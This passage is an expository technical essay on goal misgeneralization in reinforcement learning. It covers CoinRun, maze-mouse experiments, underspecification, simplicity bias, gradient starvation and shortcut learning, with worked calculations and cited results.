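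The same arithmetic applies to behaviour that has nothing to do with a proxy. A mouse that goes to the corner when the cheese is there, and runs in circles when the cheese is elsewhere, also loses at most α in training. The reward leaves behaviour in rare levels almost unconstrained, and the theorem does not explain why an agent in those levels would go competently to the wrong place.

Real training also does not pick at random from the policies within ε. When a distinguishing maze comes up and the mouse finds the cheese, it gets a reward, and the update makes its moves more probable. How much a few such mazes help is an empirical question, which Abdel Sadek's team tested in grid worlds. They also proved that an idealised form of training, which concentrates on the levels where the agent has the most regret, does not share the weakness in Theorem 1.

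Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a related result that applies beyond games with levels. They describe an environment as a network of causes and effects, together with the agent's decisions and the utility it earns in training. They call training ambiguous between two goals if both have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. Suppose training is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that diverges substantially from it outside training. If the training method might return any agent that is optimal in training, it may return one that pursues the other goal in new conditions.

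In one of Friedl's examples, an agent learns to predict whether code is correct. A human engineer labels the training data, and every label is right. The agent could learn to predict whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. Both earn full reward until the agent meets a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the training labels had contained mistakes that followed a learnable pattern, an agent could earn the most reward only by predicting what the engineer would say, mistakes included, and the fault would lie in the reward.

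Despite the word "impossibility" in the title, this result also concerns what may happen. It shows only that a method is not guaranteed to produce the intended agent if it does not favor any agent over others that do equally well in training. Gradient descent on a particular network probably does favor some of these agents.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

An observer can't tell which goal a trained mouse has learned by watching it in its training mazes, because both goals lead it to the same square. Researchers had already met this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which uses an agent's behaviour to infer the reward it seems to be maximising. Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to this earlier problem.

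Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish harmless ambiguity about an agent's reward from ambiguity that matters. Doubling every reward does not change what an agent should do in any environment, so an observer does not need to know which version is true. They call this representational unidentifiability. They also include under this term a reward that is the same everywhere, which can never be ruled out because it makes all behaviour equally good. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two rewards fit everything the observer has seen but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment.

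Their example is also a maze, in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. x may be the only square with a reward, or another square, y, may have a smaller reward that the agent collects whenever a shortest path to x passes through it. The observer can decide between these explanations by moving the walls. From one new maze, the observer learns that y is rewarding, and from another, that the agent prefers y when x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four.

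If an experimenter can freely redesign the environment, a few well-chosen experiments are enough to tell an agent's possible goals apart. Amin and Singh give the agent a choice between staying in one state and moving to another, and they test many pairs of states at once. Each round halves the number of candidates for the most rewarding state, so a hundred states take about seven rounds. The agent then chooses between individual states and a gamble on the best and worst states, which shows how much it values each state.

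They also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls on a ten-by-ten grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. When the experimenter observed a single maze, even the best of many reward estimates was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. The experimenter could identify the rewards effectively by choosing further mazes for what they would reveal. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses multiple tasks to resolve the ambiguity, with the aim of generalising to new tasks.

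In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, the designer knows the reward, but the agent receives its values only in the training levels, where other rewards would have given the same values. A similar remedy helps in both cases: an environment where the candidate goals call for different behaviour, such as CoinRun with the coin moved. However, Amin and Singh's guarantees assume that the agent behaves optimally for some fixed reward, and the CoinRun agent, which jumped endlessly against a wall, may not meet that assumption.

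### Why a test on new levels misses the fault

People often use "overfitting" both for memorised levels and for reliance on a spurious feature, but, as with image classifiers, only memorisation shows up on new examples of the same kind. CoinRun itself was built to measure memorisation. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the game and trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply. They then tested each agent on levels from the same generator that it had never played. A score of 100 means that the agent always reached the coin. These are the averages over five runs for the more capable of two networks, the type on which later goal misgeneralization experiments also drew:

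| Number of training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.39 | 66.58 |
| 500 | 99.16 | 80.25 |
| 2,000 | 97.82 | 90.92 |
| 4,000 | 97.70 | 95.87 |
| 16,000 | 98.04 | 97.77 |
| Unlimited | 98.11 | 98.29 |

An agent trained on 100 levels had partly memorised them, and its performance fell by almost 33 points on new levels. Training on 16,000 levels nearly eliminated this drop. Langosco's CoinRun agent trained on 100,000 levels, so memorisation is a poor explanation for its behaviour.

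In Cobbe's generator, the player always starts at the far left and the coin always appears at the far right. We would therefore expect a score of 98.29 on new levels from either an agent that seeks coins or one that runs to the end of the level. Testing on more levels from the same generator would not show which goal the agent learned.

Cobbe and colleagues also found that standard remedies for overfitting raised scores on new levels when an agent had only 500 levels to train on. These included penalising large parameters, covering random patches of the image with coloured rectangles, and making the agent's actions more random. Such measures might conceivably influence which goal an agent learns. The scores on new levels could not show this, though testing on levels from a different generator could. The same paper introduces a harder game, CoinRun-Platforms, which scatters several coins across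 the level and sometimes requires the agent to retrace its steps. An agent that only ran right would do badly there, even on levels from its training generator.

A few distinguishing levels in the test set may not be enough to reveal the problem. In the earlier calculation, the corner-seeking mouse lost 0.0095, or about one point on a scale of 100, when 1% of mazes were distinguishing. When Cobbe's team repeated their training on 8,000 levels, scores on new levels had a standard deviation of 1.04 points between runs. A one-point loss would be hard to notice among such differences, and anyone who noticed it might attribute it to ordinary mistakes.

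An agent can fail under distribution shift because it relies on a spurious feature or because it loses its skill. An agent that has memorised its training levels fails even without a shift, when it faces new levels from the same generator.

### Underspecification

The same problem occurs throughout machine learning. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

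Their simplest illustration is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate and how many days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, the data determine only how fast cases grow, which is the transmission rate minus one divided by the infectious period. A transmission rate of 1.1 per day with a one-day infectious period gives a growth rate of 0.1 per day, and so does a transmission rate of 0.11 with a hundred-day infectious period. Both versions fit the early case numbers equally well, so improving that fit would not help a forecaster choose between them. In the model, though, about 0.4% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version and about 69% in the second.

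D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a case where the training data favour the wrong solution. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and the marks may reflect information that isn't visible in the photograph. A classifier that ignores the ink would then do worse on the training distribution than one that uses it. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that sought the coin could have earned full reward, so the intended solution was among the best ones, but the reward did not distinguish it from the others.

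To test whether underspecification matters in practice, D'Amour's team trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. On ordinary test images, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on altered ones. A larger model first trained on 300 million other images was more accurate, but changes of seed and starting values still affected its results on altered images more than on ordinary ones.

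The seed can also affect how much a model relies on a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to rate how similar two sentences are, and all did about equally well on the standard test. They then checked whether each version rated a sentence about someone in a given profession as more similar to the same sentence about a woman or about a man. The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession was 0.3 in some versions and as high as 0.7 in others.

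To detect such differences, they recommend stress tests designed around a particular feature. One kind breaks down the results by subgroup. For example, scoring the mazes with cheese outside the corner separately would expose the corner-seeking mouse. Another kind uses data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, like the levels with a moved coin. A third changes one thing in an input and checks whether the output changes as it should. All three require the tester to suspect the right feature, and nobody can list every proxy in a complex environment in advance.

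Results varied between seeds in these experiments, but in CoinRun the agents ran past the coin regardless of their seed. If the choice between the coin and the end of the level had been random, some agents should have gone for the coin. Since the reward was the same for both, the preference for the end must have come from the networks, the training method, or the way the game presents the two features.

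## What makes a function simple, and why training favours it

The usual explanation for the CoinRun agent's behaviour is that running right is simpler than finding the coin and training favours simple solutions. Langosco and colleagues suggest that this simplicity bias is the main cause of goal misgeneralization. Whether the explanation works depends on what "simple" means, and researchers use the word for at least four different properties of a function.

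### Four meanings of "simple"

A function can be simple because it has a short description. Its Kolmogorov complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that computes it. No program can calculate this length for every function, so researchers use substitutes, such as listing the function's outputs in a fixed order and measuring how well the list compresses. If training favours short descriptions, a network should learn a compressible function from among those that fit its training data.

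A function can also be simple for a particular network, in the sense that a large share of the network's possible parameter settings produce it. Researchers measure this by setting the parameters at random many times and counting how often each function appears. They predict that functions that appear often in these random samples will also appear often after training.

A low-frequency function is one whose output changes slowly as its input changes. If you break it down into waves, it consists mostly of long ones. Networks tend to fit the long waves first, so a network whose training stops early should have learned the gradual trends in its data but not the abrupt exceptions. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) counts research on this "spectral bias" as part of the literature on simplicity bias.

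A classifier can be simple because it is close to linear. Researchers measure this by counting the straight pieces in the boundary it draws between classes. If one feature separates two classes with a single straight cut and another needs four, the network should rely on the first.

These properties often go together, but not always. For example, the rule that answers "yes" when a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones has a short description. But changing any digit flips the answer, so the rule has the highest possible frequency, and no single straight cut separates the two answers.

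### Counting parameter settings

The argument from parameter settings starts with the parameter-function map, a term from *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018). The map matches each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network computes with that setting. Many settings produce the same function. If one function takes up far more of the space of settings than another, a search that stops anywhere among the good settings will probably stop at one that produces the more common function.

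Valle Pérez's team used a small network to see how unequal the shares are. The network had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and a single output of 0 or 1. Seven inputs allow 128 different input strings, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The team drew random parameters up to ten billion times, and some functions appeared again and again. If every function had been equally likely, the team would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. From the frequencies, they estimated that the most common function is about 10³⁹ times as likely as the rarest. Most of that range is extrapolated, because ten billion draws can directly reveal differences of only about ten orders of magnitude.

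All the common functions had outputs that compressed well. Common functions also tended to have short logical formulas and outputs that were less sensitive to changes in the input, so several kinds of simplicity went together in this network. The pattern agrees with a bound from information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability that random parameters produce the function f, K(f) is its approximate description length, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, every extra bit of description halves the highest probability a function can have. The bound doesn't prove that networks are biased, because it would also allow all functions to be equally rare. The bias itself is a measurement.

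A 2022 forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, offers a geometric intuition for why simple functions take up more of parameter space. In a network with three parameters, a behaviour that requires one of them to have a particular value leaves the other two free, so the settings that produce it form a plane. A behaviour that requires particular values for two parameters leaves only a line. A search through the space is more likely to reach the plane than the line.

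Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on a small batch of examples, rather than by drawing parameters at random. Valle Pérez's team assumed that SGD finds each function that fits the training data roughly in proportion to the share of parameter settings that produce it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, report that this is roughly true, both in their own experiments with seven-input functions and in an earlier study of many data sets and architectures.

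Mingard's team also tested whether the bias affects what a network learns. They used a type of network whose simplicity bias weakens when its initial parameters are more spread out. They trained strongly and weakly biased versions on 64 of the 128 input strings until both made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. When the correct function was simple, the weakly biased network made many more mistakes. When the function was very complex, both did badly. A learner that picked at random from the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data would do no better than chance.

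The bias has to be very strong to have this effect, because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. The number of functions roughly doubles with every extra bit of description. Even in the weakly biased network, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, yet the network tended to end up with functions more complex than the correct one. The strongly biased network, which resembles those in common use, most often ended up with a function simpler than the correct one. A bias this strong helps when the correct function is simple, but one would also expect it in a network that learns shortcuts.

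### Networks that ignored half of each picture

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested the bias on images with a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection above a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection. Every image in one class combined a 0 with a car, and every image in the other combined a 1 with a truck, so a network could tell the classes apart by the digit, the vehicle or both.

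Four standard image networks, trained on 50,000 of these pictures, all classified new ones perfectly. When the experimenters shuffled the digit halves among the test pictures, so that the digits no longer matched the classes, the networks did no better than chance. Shuffling the vehicle halves had no effect on their answers and almost none on their confidence, which shows that all four relied on the digit alone.

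The vehicles were not too hard to learn, since one of the networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy without any digits. But the digits allowed 100% accuracy, so the networks may have relied on them partly because they were the more accurate clue in practice.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues removed this difference with artificial data. Each example was a list of numbers. In one position, the number was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut separated them. In every other position, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cuts. Any one position was enough to identify the class, and networks reached 100% accuracy when the one-cut position was missing. When it was present, they used only that position, even in a test with 249 five-band positions. The one-cut position was no more accurate than the others, so accuracy cannot explain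 why the networks relied on it.

They also proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer, using data with a one-cut position, a three-band position and many positions of pure noise. Training makes the weights on the one-cut position large and leaves those on the three-band position close to their initial values. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier experiments used partly artificial pictures because researchers lacked a general definition of a "feature". They define simplicity bias rigorously, but again only for networks with one hidden layer. For deep networks, the evidence is experimental. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extends the picture test to ten digits paired with ten kinds of object, and its networks also relied mainly on the digits.

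A network might recognise the vehicle internally without using it for its answer. Yunis (2026) investigated this in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* with a spectral analysis, which breaks each layer's table of weights into separate directions and ranks them by strength. Performance depends mostly on the strongest directions. In several kinds of network, removing the weaker half changed performance little.

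Yunis trained a network on the digit-and-vehicle pictures and recorded its strongest directions. He then trained again, removing the part of each update that lay along those directions, and repeated this over several rounds. Networks from the later rounds learned to use the vehicles. He also trained simple classifiers to read the vehicle from the networks' middle layers, which worked substantially less well for networks from early rounds than for those from late rounds. Ordinary training therefore seems to leave the vehicle poorly represented, not just unused, although the same network can learn it when the easier solution is unavailable. The method did not work on larger image-classification networks, so Yunis had to use a different one for them.

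### Weighing errors against complexity

In these pictures the simple clue was never wrong. When a simple rule makes mistakes, a theory of simplicity bias has to specify how many it can make before training favours a more complex but more accurate rule. Marty and colleagues base their answer on data compression.

Suppose a sender wants to transmit the labels of a data set to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender first describes a rule for predicting labels and then sends whatever extra information the receiver needs to correct the rule's predictions. For N examples, the total length of the message is

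L(p) + N × (average bits per label, given the rule p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. Marty's team propose that networks behave approximately as if they had learned the rule with the shortest total message.

Suppose a shortcut takes 20 bits to describe and is wrong in 5% of cases, while the true rule takes 300 bits and is never wrong. With the shortcut, an efficient code uses log₂(1/0.95) = 0.074 bits for each label the shortcut gets right and log₂(1/0.05) = 4.32 bits for each one it gets wrong, an average of 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.286 bits per case. Encoding the labels for N cases therefore takes 20 + 0.286N bits with the shortcut and 300 bits with the true rule.

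With 100 cases, the shortcut gives a message of about 49 bits, compared with 300 for the true rule. The two messages are equally long when N is 280/0.286, or about 980 cases, and beyond that the true rule gives the shorter message. If the shortcut is wrong in only 1% of cases, its errors add about 0.081 bits per case, and the true rule gives the shorter message only after about 3,500 cases. If the shortcut is never wrong, the totals remain 20 and 300 bits however much data there is. This happens in CoinRun when the coin never moves, so training on more levels of the same kind cannot make the coin-seeking rule give the shorter message.

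Marty's team tested the theory on pictures of coloured digits. The task was to judge whether the digit was above or below five, and the colour was an easier but less reliable clue. They trained networks on data sets of different sizes and recorded the size at which networks switched from relying mainly on colour to mainly on shape. When the colour clue was noisier, networks switched at a smaller size, as the theory predicts. However, the switch was gradual, while the theory predicts a sudden one.

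In another set of tests, more data made the networks less robust. Each picture of a digit had a small pattern at its edge that predicted the label better than the digit's shape did, but using it required memorising a whole bank of patterns. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on shape, but with more data they switched to the patterns, which would be useless anywhere they had changed. With a larger bank, the switch took more data. Across all the tests, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

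This agreement is less independent than it looks, because Marty's team estimated a rule's description length by training the same kind of network on data where only one feature was informative and adding up its excess errors until it had learned the feature. A "simple" rule in this experiment is therefore one that the network learns from few examples. The result shows that the speed at which networks learn each feature separately predicts which one they will use when both are present, but not that they will use the feature that a shorter computer program can compute.

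One result from Shah, Tamuly and colleagues appears to contradict the compression account. They made their one-cut feature unreliable, so that it allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the more complex features still allowed 100%. Networks still used only the one-cut feature and scored about 95% on new examples, although the same amount of data was enough for them to learn the complex features on their own. But that may have been too little data to make them switch. The simple feature gave no information in a recognisable tenth of the data, so relying on it required only about 0.1 extra bits per example. To favour a switch, the data set would need about ten examples for every extra bit of complexity. The experiment would count more clearly against the compression account if the networks had kept using the simple feature as the data set grew well past that size.

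### Simple policies in reinforcement learning

All these experiments used labelled examples. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) studies simplicity in agents that learn from reward. It extends singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models where many parameter settings produce the same behaviour.

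The theory measures complexity with a number λ, the learning coefficient. The parameter settings near a trained network that perform almost as well form a region. This region shrinks as the standard for "almost as well" becomes stricter, and λ describes how fast. A small λ means that the region stays relatively large, so λ is closely related to a function's share of parameter settings. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that "simpler" in this theory means having a smaller λ rather than fewer parameters.

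Elliott's team consider an idealised learner that assigns a probability to every region of parameter space and updates it after each episode. The learner favours the region with the lowest value of

F = nG + λ log n,

where n is the number of episodes and G is the regret, the average amount by which the policy's return falls short of the best possible. As in the compression account, the cost of mistakes grows in proportion to the amount of data. The cost of complexity also grows, but only with the logarithm of n. A simple policy with some regret can therefore win at first and lose later.

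If two policies have no regret in training, the first term is zero for both, so which one is favoured depends on λ. The simpler policy's advantage grows with n, so in this theory, further training with the cheese always in the corner strengthens the preference for that policy. *Patterning* (2026) describes the same role for λ in learning from labelled data, where it determines which of several equally accurate solutions the idealised learner favours.

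Elliott and colleagues tested the theory with a mouse in a room of eleven by eleven squares without inner walls. In their main experiment, the cheese was at a random position in 60% of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. The mouse's policy stayed almost the same for long periods and then changed quickly, typically passing through three stages. The table gives the average estimate of λ over 25 training runs.

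| Stage | What the mouse does | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, whatever it sees | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest route to the cheese | 329 |

Regret fell and complexity rose at each change, as the theory predicts. If training had stopped during the second stage, the mouse would have had the wrong goal, even though most of its training episodes had random cheese positions. The estimates varied considerably between runs (the standard deviation was 85 in the last stage), but the averages were far apart.

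The formula also shows roughly how long a simple policy can last. If the estimates for the second and third stages are accurate and the corner-seeking policy has an extra regret of 0.01, the idealised learner would switch to seeking the cheese after about 250,000 episodes. With an extra regret of 0.001, it would switch after about three million.

These figures apply only to the idealised learner. The theorem behind the formula also assumes, in effect, that an agent can never get more than the best expected return by luck, which holds if a given move in a given situation always has the same result. Nobody has yet worked out the exact relation between this learner and SGD. The mouse's three stages are evidence that the two behave similarly in a small room, though the mouse skipped the second stage under some settings.

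### Is "go right" simpler than "go to the coin"?

None of these experiments measured complexity in CoinRun, so the case for simplicity there rests on argument and on comparison with other tasks.

"Go right" and "go to the coin" are equally short in words, but the network has to compute more to go to the coin. Both policies have to avoid hazards, but to reach a coin anywhere in the level, the actor must also detect the coin, compare its position with the player's and turn back when the coin is behind the player. The coin-seeking policy therefore probably has the longer description. Its output also changes more from picture to picture, and it constrains the parameters more, so it should occupy a smaller share of the possible parameter settings. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* makes a similar argument by comparing "go to the end" with "pick up the coin and go to the end".

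The closest measurement comes from Elliott's mouse. Its simplest policy ignored the picture and moved up or left, much as the CoinRun agent moved right. The policy that could find cheese anywhere had a λ more than ten times as large. But the mouse's room had no obstacles, whereas in CoinRun both policies also need the skill to survive, which may account for most of each policy's complexity.

The argument is weaker for the critic, which learned to value the end wall. The critic has to recognise something in the picture in either case, and "a wall is near" is not obviously a shorter rule than "a coin is near". The wall is much larger on the screen, so it may be easier to extract from the pixels. The ease with which a feature can be extracted is called its availability.

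A corner-seeking mouse and a cheese-seeking mouse both have to find their way through a maze, so neither policy is simple, but the cheese-seeking mouse must also take account of where the cheese is. The mice that Mini and colleagues studied pursued distant cheese only if its position had varied enough in training, as we would expect if networks learn to use the cheese's position only when ignoring it reduces reward.

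The same forum post applies the idea to a game in which an agent scores points for apples and needs shields to survive monsters. Training episodes were short and usually ended while monsters were still around. In longer test episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone. "Collect shields and apples" is a simpler rule than "collect apples, and shields while there are monsters". But episodes without monsters were also uncommon in training, so learning the exception would have earned the agent little extra reward.

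All these explanations are weakened by coming after the result, because once an agent has learned a goal, it is usually possible to find some sense in which that goal was the simpler one. A stronger test would measure the complexity of two policies first and then predict which one training will produce. The post proposes steps towards this, such as training hundreds of copies of an agent and estimating how many dimensions of parameter space each solution takes up, but it reports no such experiment. One reader objected that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how much space the finished solutions take up.

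### How the network and the optimiser change what is simple

No goal is simple for every agent, because the length of a description depends on the language it uses. For a neural network, its design and training method serve as the language. Marty and colleagues therefore define description length relative to a particular learning algorithm, and they suggest that earlier training on varied data can make a complex rule easier to learn. Mingard's team changed the strength of the simplicity bias by changing only the spread of the initial parameters.

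The optimiser, the procedure that uses errors to adjust the parameters, also affects which functions training favours. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser popular for its speed, in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. Muon rescales each update so that it changes a layer's weights equally strongly in every direction the update contains. In simplified networks without nonlinear steps, SGD learns the strongest pattern in the data first and the weaker ones later, while a simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same time and rate.

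To see what this means for shortcuts, Dragutinović's team added one bright pixel to pictures of handwritten digits. The pixel's position indicated the digit, so a network could read either the handwriting or the pixel. After training, the team tested the networks on pictures in which the two indicated different digits. The network trained with SGD relied more on the handwriting, and the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. Both networks were trained on the same data, so the optimiser caused the difference.

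In another of their experiments, losing the simplicity bias made a network generalise worse. The network had to translate four numbers from any of seven input formats into any of seven output formats, but was trained on only some of the combinations. With SGD, it learned the simple solution, one shared rule, and handled the combinations it had never seen. With the simplified version of Muon, it fitted its training combinations perfectly but failed on most of the others.

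Dragutinović and colleagues also varied the brightness of the added pixel and tested how well each network could read digits without it. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, but Muon did better when it was bright. The rule "look at where the pixel is" requires the same short program and the same straight cuts at any brightness, so neither measure of simplicity can explain the reversal. The strength of the signal must also affect what the network learns.

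## How gradient descent settles on the most available feature

A signal's strength matters because gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. A bright pixel is a large number, so its weight changes faster than a dim pixel's. This difference in speed becomes a lasting preference for the stronger signal, as a small calculation shows.

### Two features that always agree

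As an illustration, suppose each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two features that each reveal it. The strong feature equals 4y and the weak feature equals y. A model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. It answers +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Both weights start at zero.

The margin m is the model's output multiplied by the label, so it is positive for a correct answer and grows with the model's confidence. Training minimises the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), which is the two-class form of the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use. Each step of gradient descent adds to each weight

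learning rate × 1/(1 + e^m) × feature × label.

The second factor is the error signal, the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer, and it is the same for both weights. The first factor, feature times label, is 4 for the strong feature and 1 for the weak one, so the weights grow in the ratio 4 to 1. Each weight is then multiplied by its feature again to produce the output, so the strong feature contributes 4 × 4 = 16 for every 1 × 1 = 1 from the weak feature, which is 16/17 of the output, or about 94%.

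| Margin | Weight on strong feature | Weight on weak feature | Error signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.235 | 0.059 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.471 | 0.118 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.235 | 0.018 |

If the two features disagree after training, the model follows the strong one. At a margin of 4, it gives the strong feature's answer a probability of 97%. Longer training does not change which feature the model follows, because every step adds to the two weights in the same ratio.

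The model could learn the weak feature, which is enough for perfect accuracy on its own. Without the strong feature, the weak one would have a weight of 4 by the time the margin reached 4, compared with 0.235 here, but training would take about 17 times as many steps. When both features are present, the strong one makes the model's answers confident long before that many steps. The error signal has by then fallen from 0.5 to 0.018, so the weak feature's weight grows very little.

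### Gradient starvation

In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where the most frequent features in a data set prevent a network from learning rarer but equally informative ones. Frequency has much the same effect as strength. In a simplified network where each class consists of one repeated example, they found that the time needed to reach a given confidence is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the input and to the class's share of the data. If the inputs are equally large, a class with 80% of the examples reaches that confidence about four times as fast as one with 20%.

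Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) defined the term precisely in *Gradient Starvation*. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. In the illustration, the second feature has strength 1 and the margin is 4. The second feature contributes 2 to that margin when the first has strength 1, 0.8 when the first has strength 2, and 0.235 when the first has strength 4.

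The theorem shows that starvation occurs in an idealised network with two features of unequal strength that overlap slightly in the training examples. The network is so wide that its output is approximately linear in its parameters, and it is trained to minimise cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights. A "feature" here is a mathematical direction in the network's response to the data, not an object in a picture. Two clues that agree in every example, as in the illustration, would count as a single feature, so the theorem does not cover that case, although the effects are related.

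In their main demonstration, Pezeshki's team trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points on a plane. Each class forms a crescent, and the two crescents curve around each other. In one arrangement, no straight line separates the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. In the other, the team shifted the points slightly, which opened a gap of 0.1 between the classes. The network then learned a nearly straight boundary through the gap, using the horizontal coordinate and ignoring the vertical one. It classified the training points confidently, although many lay very close to the boundary.

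Pezeshki and colleagues tried the usual remedies on the second arrangement:

- training for longer
- weight decay, which penalises large weights
- dropout, which switches off random units during training
- batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network
- the Adam optimiser in place of plain gradient descent
- a different network architecture or coordinate system

None of these changes produced a curved boundary, as we would expect if the problem is a missing error signal. Once the horizontal coordinate suffices, none of them creates an error that would train the network to use the vertical one.

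Spectral decoupling, a penalty on the square of the network's output, did work. A network can reduce its loss on an example by relying more on a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. Relying more on the old feature also raises the output for every other example with that feature, which increases the penalty. Learning a new feature avoids much of that increase.

Pezeshki's team also tested the penalty on coloured digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. The colour matched the label in 80% of one half of the training data and 90% of the other, but in only 10% of the test data. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test, and one trained with the penalty scored 68.4%. When the team removed the digits and left only the colours, both networks scored 9.4%. The second network had therefore learned the colour too, but its predictions from colour were less confident, so the digit's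 shape could outweigh the colour.

These figures slightly overstate how well the method works, because the team chose its settings with access to the test data. Starvation also doesn't fully explain the ordinary network's reliance on colour, because colour was the better predictor during training. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. An ideal classifier would also have used colour.

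### Predictivity and availability

To measure a network's preference for easy features, researchers have to subtract the reliance that the data justify. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) does this by separating a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the correct label in the training data. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input or, more precisely, whatever makes the network more likely to use the feature than its predictivity would justify.

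That definition could become circular if the only sign of a feature's availability were that networks used it. Hermann's team avoided this by generating data in which they could set each property separately. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a label y of +1 or −1 at random.
2. Draw two numbers from bell curves centred on μ_s·y and μ_c·y, one for the shortcut feature and one for the core feature. The sign of each number is a guess at the label, and μ determines how often the guess is right. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and a μ of 1.04 gives 85%.
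3. Multiply each number by an amplification factor, spread it over 100 inputs in a random direction, and add the two patterns together.

Amplifying a feature changes its availability but not its predictivity, because multiplying a number by 64 does not change its sign. In some experiments, Hermann and colleagues also passed a feature through layers of a random network before adding it to the input, which made it harder to extract.

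Even among examples with the same label, the two numbers had a correlation of 0.6. If the core feature has a predictivity of 90% and the shortcut 85%, the best possible classifier gives the core number about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut number. Amplifying the shortcut 64 times should not matter, because the classifier can divide the shortcut's weight by 64 and give the same answers.

Hermann's team tested each trained network on 900 combinations of the two numbers, including many where they pointed to different labels. They compared its answers with those of a classifier that used only the shortcut and one that used only the core feature. The resulting reliance score runs from −1 for core only to +1 for shortcut only. The shortcut bias is then

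bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier.

When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the one that was amplified more. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. A perfectly rational learner would never do this, and the result shows that networks don't simply rely on the most predictive feature.

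With an amplification ratio of 64 and a shortcut of 85% predictivity, deeper networks were more biased towards the shortcut. Networks with nonlinear units, which let a network learn more than a weighted sum of its inputs, were also more biased than linear ones. The default network had eight layers, so the effect was not confined to tiny models. Burying the core feature more deeply in the input also shifted networks towards the shortcut.

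A feature in an image can be available because it is big. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, on images containing a circle and a square, whose colours encoded the shortcut and core numbers. When the colours were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle increased with the circle's size relative to the square. When the circle was four times the square's size, the network relied more on the circle even if its colour was less predictive.

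A similar effect appeared in more realistic pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds. The bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on pictures where bird and background disagreed fell much faster than it would for the best possible classifier. Making the bird larger, cutting away pieces of the background or removing the background's colour all made networks rely more on the bird. Because these experiments changed the pictures directly, they are better evidence of cause than a correlation between a feature's size and how much networks use it. They also support the explanation that scenery caused camera-trap errors, though they do not show how many it caused.

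### Why linear models came out nearly unbiased

Linear models in these experiments showed little shortcut bias, but the linear model in the illustration drew 94% of its output from a strong feature when there was no statistical reason to favor it.

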